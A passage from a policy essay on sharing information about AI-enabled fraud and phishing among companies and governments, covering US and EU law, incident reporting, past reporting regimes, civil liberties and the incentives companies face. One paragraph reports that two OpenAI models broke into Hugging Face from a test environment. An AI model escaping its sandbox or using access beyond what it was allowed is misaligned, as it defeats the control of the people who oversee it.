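But the Act could lapse within days. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest lasts until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul is blocking a long renewal until it bans the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Michael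 Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add subjects such as distillation attacks.

The Fourth Amendment also limits a government body, because it restricts searches by the state but not by companies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that people keep a right to privacy in phone location data even after they let Google store it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable (Laperruque and Ringrose, *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, 2026). The ruling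 doesn't mention chatbots, but Best Lawyers argues that its reasoning fits prompts. That seems right, since a year of prompts can reveal at least as much as a few hours of movements.

### What European law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an email address or phone number is personal data even if it belongs to a scammer, and a network address usually is too. A company needs a legal basis to share such data. Preventing fraud can provide one as a legitimate interest, but the company still has to weigh that interest against the person's rights, share no more than the purpose requires and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Conversations about health or politics get stronger protection. So do data about criminal offences, which could affect a shared list of suspected fraudsters. A separate directive protects the confidentiality of emails and private messages.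 The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous totals.

Competition law raises the opposite problem, because sharing totals may cause trouble. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition. Rivals learn nothing useful about a company's business from a scam domain, but they might from the number of active accounts each product had last month. Analysts need those figures as denominators, so companies could send them to an independent body that publishes only combined or older numbers. Companies should also decide separately whom to ban, because an agreement to refuse the same customers could be illegal.

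| Law | Prompts and messages | Account data | Indicators | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act (US) | Forbids disclosure without an exception | Allows disclosure to companies but restricts it to governments | Depends on whether the indicator came from content or account records | Does not apply |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (US) | Protects sharing only of parts that describe a cyber threat | Protects sharing only of details directly related to the threat | Protects sharing | Has little relevance |
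| GDPR (EU) | Requires a legal basis, with stricter rules for sensitive subjects | Requires a legal basis | Requires a legal basis if the indicator can identify a person | Does not apply to anonymous totals |
| Competition law (EU) | Has little relevance | Matters if companies agree to refuse the same customers | Has little relevance | Restricts recent figures that reveal one company's business |

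### What companies already have to report

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. According to the law firm BCLP, these are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

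The Act does not settle whether fraud by a user counts as a serious incident, which it defines as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including serious harm to property. "Indirectly" could cover a phishing campaign. But a model that writes a polite notice on request has not malfunctioned, and a £3,000 loss is unlikely to be serious enough. The attacks through hotel Wi-Fi would be more likely to qualify. The duty also depends on harm, which a model provider usually can't see.

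Companies and lawmakers seem unsure too. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that the Act may not have required. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

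California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Theft by deception can count as one, but only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and a single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. That dollar threshold is higher than the total AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

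Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, fits fraud much better. Regulated businesses must send the consumer regulator scam intelligence, such as links and phone numbers, whether or not anyone used AI. The duties begin only as ministers designate each sector and the detailed rules take effect. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms as the first sectors, but not model providers. If the Larkfield operator drafted the notice in Australia, the framework would be aimed at the bank that held the stolen money, not the company whose model wrote the text.

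### What happened to bank and child-abuse reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is one older example of a law that makes private companies report their customers. It requires US banks to keep records and report suspicious transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, and de Mello Barreto lists the reasons that would matter for AI: the government still needed legal process to see the records, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and those records had a clear connection to crime.

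American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Europol found in 2017 that investigators in the EU followed up on only about a tenth of the reports they received.

Banks have a strong incentive to report too many customers. Suppose the fine for failing to report a criminal customer is $1 million, and the regulator discovers one failure in 100. Each unreported criminal then costs the bank $10,000 on average. If a report costs $50 to file, the bank saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of being a criminal exceeds 0.5%, even though up to 199 in 200 customers near that threshold are innocent. A model provider under the same rule would forward its classifier's flags without investigating them.

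US law also requires online services to report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) any child sexual abuse material they find, but it does not require them to search for it. That distinction has kept the law constitutional, because if the government ordered companies to search, the searches could count as government searches and require warrants. A federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

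De Mello Barreto notes a drawback: a company can avoid reporting by not looking. It can also make looking impossible, as WhatsApp does by encrypting private messages. A model provider could do the same by running models on customers' devices or by offering more zero-retention agreements.

Report counts can depend heavily on the reporting format. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, partly because a new option let companies bundle many reports about one viral image. Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers found in 2024 that police struggled to pick out urgent cases because many companies left basic details out of their reports. American police may also need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at, so fully automatic reports can be easy to send but slow to use.

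Fraud reports could avoid some of these problems if a company filed one for each campaign instead of each account. The form could require the case grade, the dates, the indicators and a statement of whether a person had checked the evidence. Regulators could fine companies for persistently poor detection rather than single missed cases, which would remove most of the reason to report everybody.

### Three possible arrangements

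The simplest arrangement is for pairs of companies to exchange leads directly, as WhatsApp and OpenAI did. Two companies can start quickly and share sensitive details with people they trust, but the number of agreements grows fast as more join. Linking *n* organisations takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, so 20 organisations would need 190. If each took 40 hours of legal work, the total would be 7,600 hours. Only the large companies would sign many of them, and small banks, schools and the hosts of open-weight models would probably be left out.

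With an industry clearing house, all 20 organisations use the same format and each signs one agreement, for a total of 800 hours. Section 314(b) of the USA Patriot Act offers a legal model from banking. It lets American financial firms that notify the Treasury share suspicions about money laundering with one another, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow the rules. A fraud exchange would need similar protection for scams that the 2015 Act does not cover. The main danger is that one wrong entry reaches every member at once. The members also control what the clearing house publishes, and they have little reason to publish embarrassing figures.

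A public body could receive totals and samples and leave live leads to the companies. Only a public body could require unwilling companies to report. It would cost taxpayers money and need staff who can check what companies send, and such staff may be hard to find. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office was their single contact point for the AI Act, according to 高.

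Government exchanges can also depend too heavily on a few contributors. The US Department of Homeland Security runs a free service that automatically sends indicators between computers. The department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing.

| Arrangement | Cost | Coverage | Main risk |
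|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange between pairs of companies | Low for one pair, high for many | Large companies that already know one another | Nobody outside can check for errors or unfair bans |
| Industry clearing house | Moderate, with one agreement for each member | All members, but not companies that decline to join | A wrong entry spreads to everybody |
| Public body that receives totals and samples | High, with a new law and permanent staff | Every company that the law names | Governments may seek access to conversations for other purposes |

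It would probably be best to have a clearing house for domains and other urgent indicators, and a separate public office for statistics. An office that only compiles statistics doesn't need names, and companies can be franker with it if it can't ban or prosecute anyone. Separating the two also makes it easier to record which campaigns a company found through someone else's lead, and any estimate based on overlapping lists requires that record. In the United States, the statistics office probably couldn't receive sample prompts from companies without the users' consent, so independent auditors would have to read them on the provider's premises and send the office only the results.

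### The civil-liberties objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, marriages and politics. Auditing a fraud detector means reading unflagged conversations, almost all of them innocent. The prospect of an audit can harm people even if nobody ever reads their conversations. For example, a woman who wants advice about leaving a violent husband may not ask if she thinks a stranger might read the question.

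Once a company can search everyone's conversations for a scam, others will want to use the same search. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), American investigators in a 2025 child exploitation case had a warrant that identified a ChatGPT user by one prompt, about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. That request concerned one person, but the same technique could list everyone who asked about a particular protest. Pfefferkorn points to geofence warrants, which make a company identify every phone near a crime scene. After Google began to comply, they grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

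Wrongful bans can also do lasting damage. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as abuse, and Google closed his account, which held his email, photos and phone number. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. If five other companies had automatically copied Google's decision, he would have lost six accounts and had to persuade each company that Google had made a mistake.

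Some governments would use a fraud exchange against their critics. In March 2022 a Russian court convicted the opposition leader Alexei Navalny of fraud over donations to his own organisations. A Russian police request for the accounts of "fraudsters" linked to his website would have looked like any other fraud request. Senator Paul objects to the 2015 Act because of a related worry that officials will use contacts with technology companies to suppress speech.

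Defenders of monitoring reply that providers already scan conversations, and that clear rules would protect users better than each company's private judgement. De Mello Barreto proposes that automated systems look only for specified dangers, that companies never send unflagged conversations in bulk, and that they delete what they collect after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves it. He would also bar the police from using the data for other purposes, set up independent oversight boards, and let people sue if someone misuses their data. But he designed these safeguards for catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons, and argues that monitoring is acceptable partly because it focuses on the gravest threats. Phishing is far more common but far less deadly, so it justifies less intrusion.

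Much of the objection doesn't apply to phishing if companies share as little as possible, a rule known as minimisation. Platforms can block the Larkfield domain without seeing any prompts, and a yearly total doesn't identify anyone. Retention limits are more of a compromise, because a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days can't use them to help a romance-scam victim who complains two years later. It could keep confirmed scam domains and phone numbers for longer than the conversations they came from.

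A good appeal process would tell users which rule they had supposedly broken, have a person review the case, and notify every company that received the accusation if the ban was a mistake. Banks are a poor model because US law forbids them to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Australia's scam law, a better model, protects businesses that block suspicious activity in good faith while they investigate, but only for up to 28 days. Some scammers would use the explanation to improve their methods, but a short one needn't reveal how the detector works.

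Audits can catch a company that reads too much or bans too readily, but they offer little protection against an abusive government, which may choose the auditors. An international exchange should therefore accept an indicator from any government only with evidence that someone could check, such as the scam message itself, and never because of a criminal charge alone.

### Why careful companies look worse

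Suppose 1,000 scammers use each of two rival chatbots. The first company has a large team looking for them and finds 500, while the second has a small team and finds 50. If both publish their totals, the first appears to have ten times as much fraud. Its rival can advertise its own product as safer, and a regulator who looks only at totals may investigate the wrong company.

The first company also gets little in return, because most of the benefit goes to banks, email users and people who have never used its chatbot. UK banks have a better reason to look for fraud, because since October 2024 they have had to refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. No similar rule makes a model provider pay for a scam that its model helped to write. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because victims rarely know which model the scammer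 used, if any.

A public body could make honest companies look less bad by publishing detection rates next to totals. If it measured the rates with test accounts that imitate scammers, it would find roughly 50% and 5% in this example, which would make the first company look better. It should delay publishing figures for individual companies because scammers could use them to choose a chatbot. It could also promise not to fine a company on the basis of the company's own report. Employees could expose companies that hide what they find, and the AI Office already has a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

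Voluntary promises leave these incentives mostly unchanged. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. A company could therefore send an alert weeks after a phishing campaign had ended and still keep its promise. Google and Meta, which run Gmail and WhatsApp, did not sign, so the Paris Call would not have required WhatsApp to send OpenAI its tip about the Cambodian scam network.
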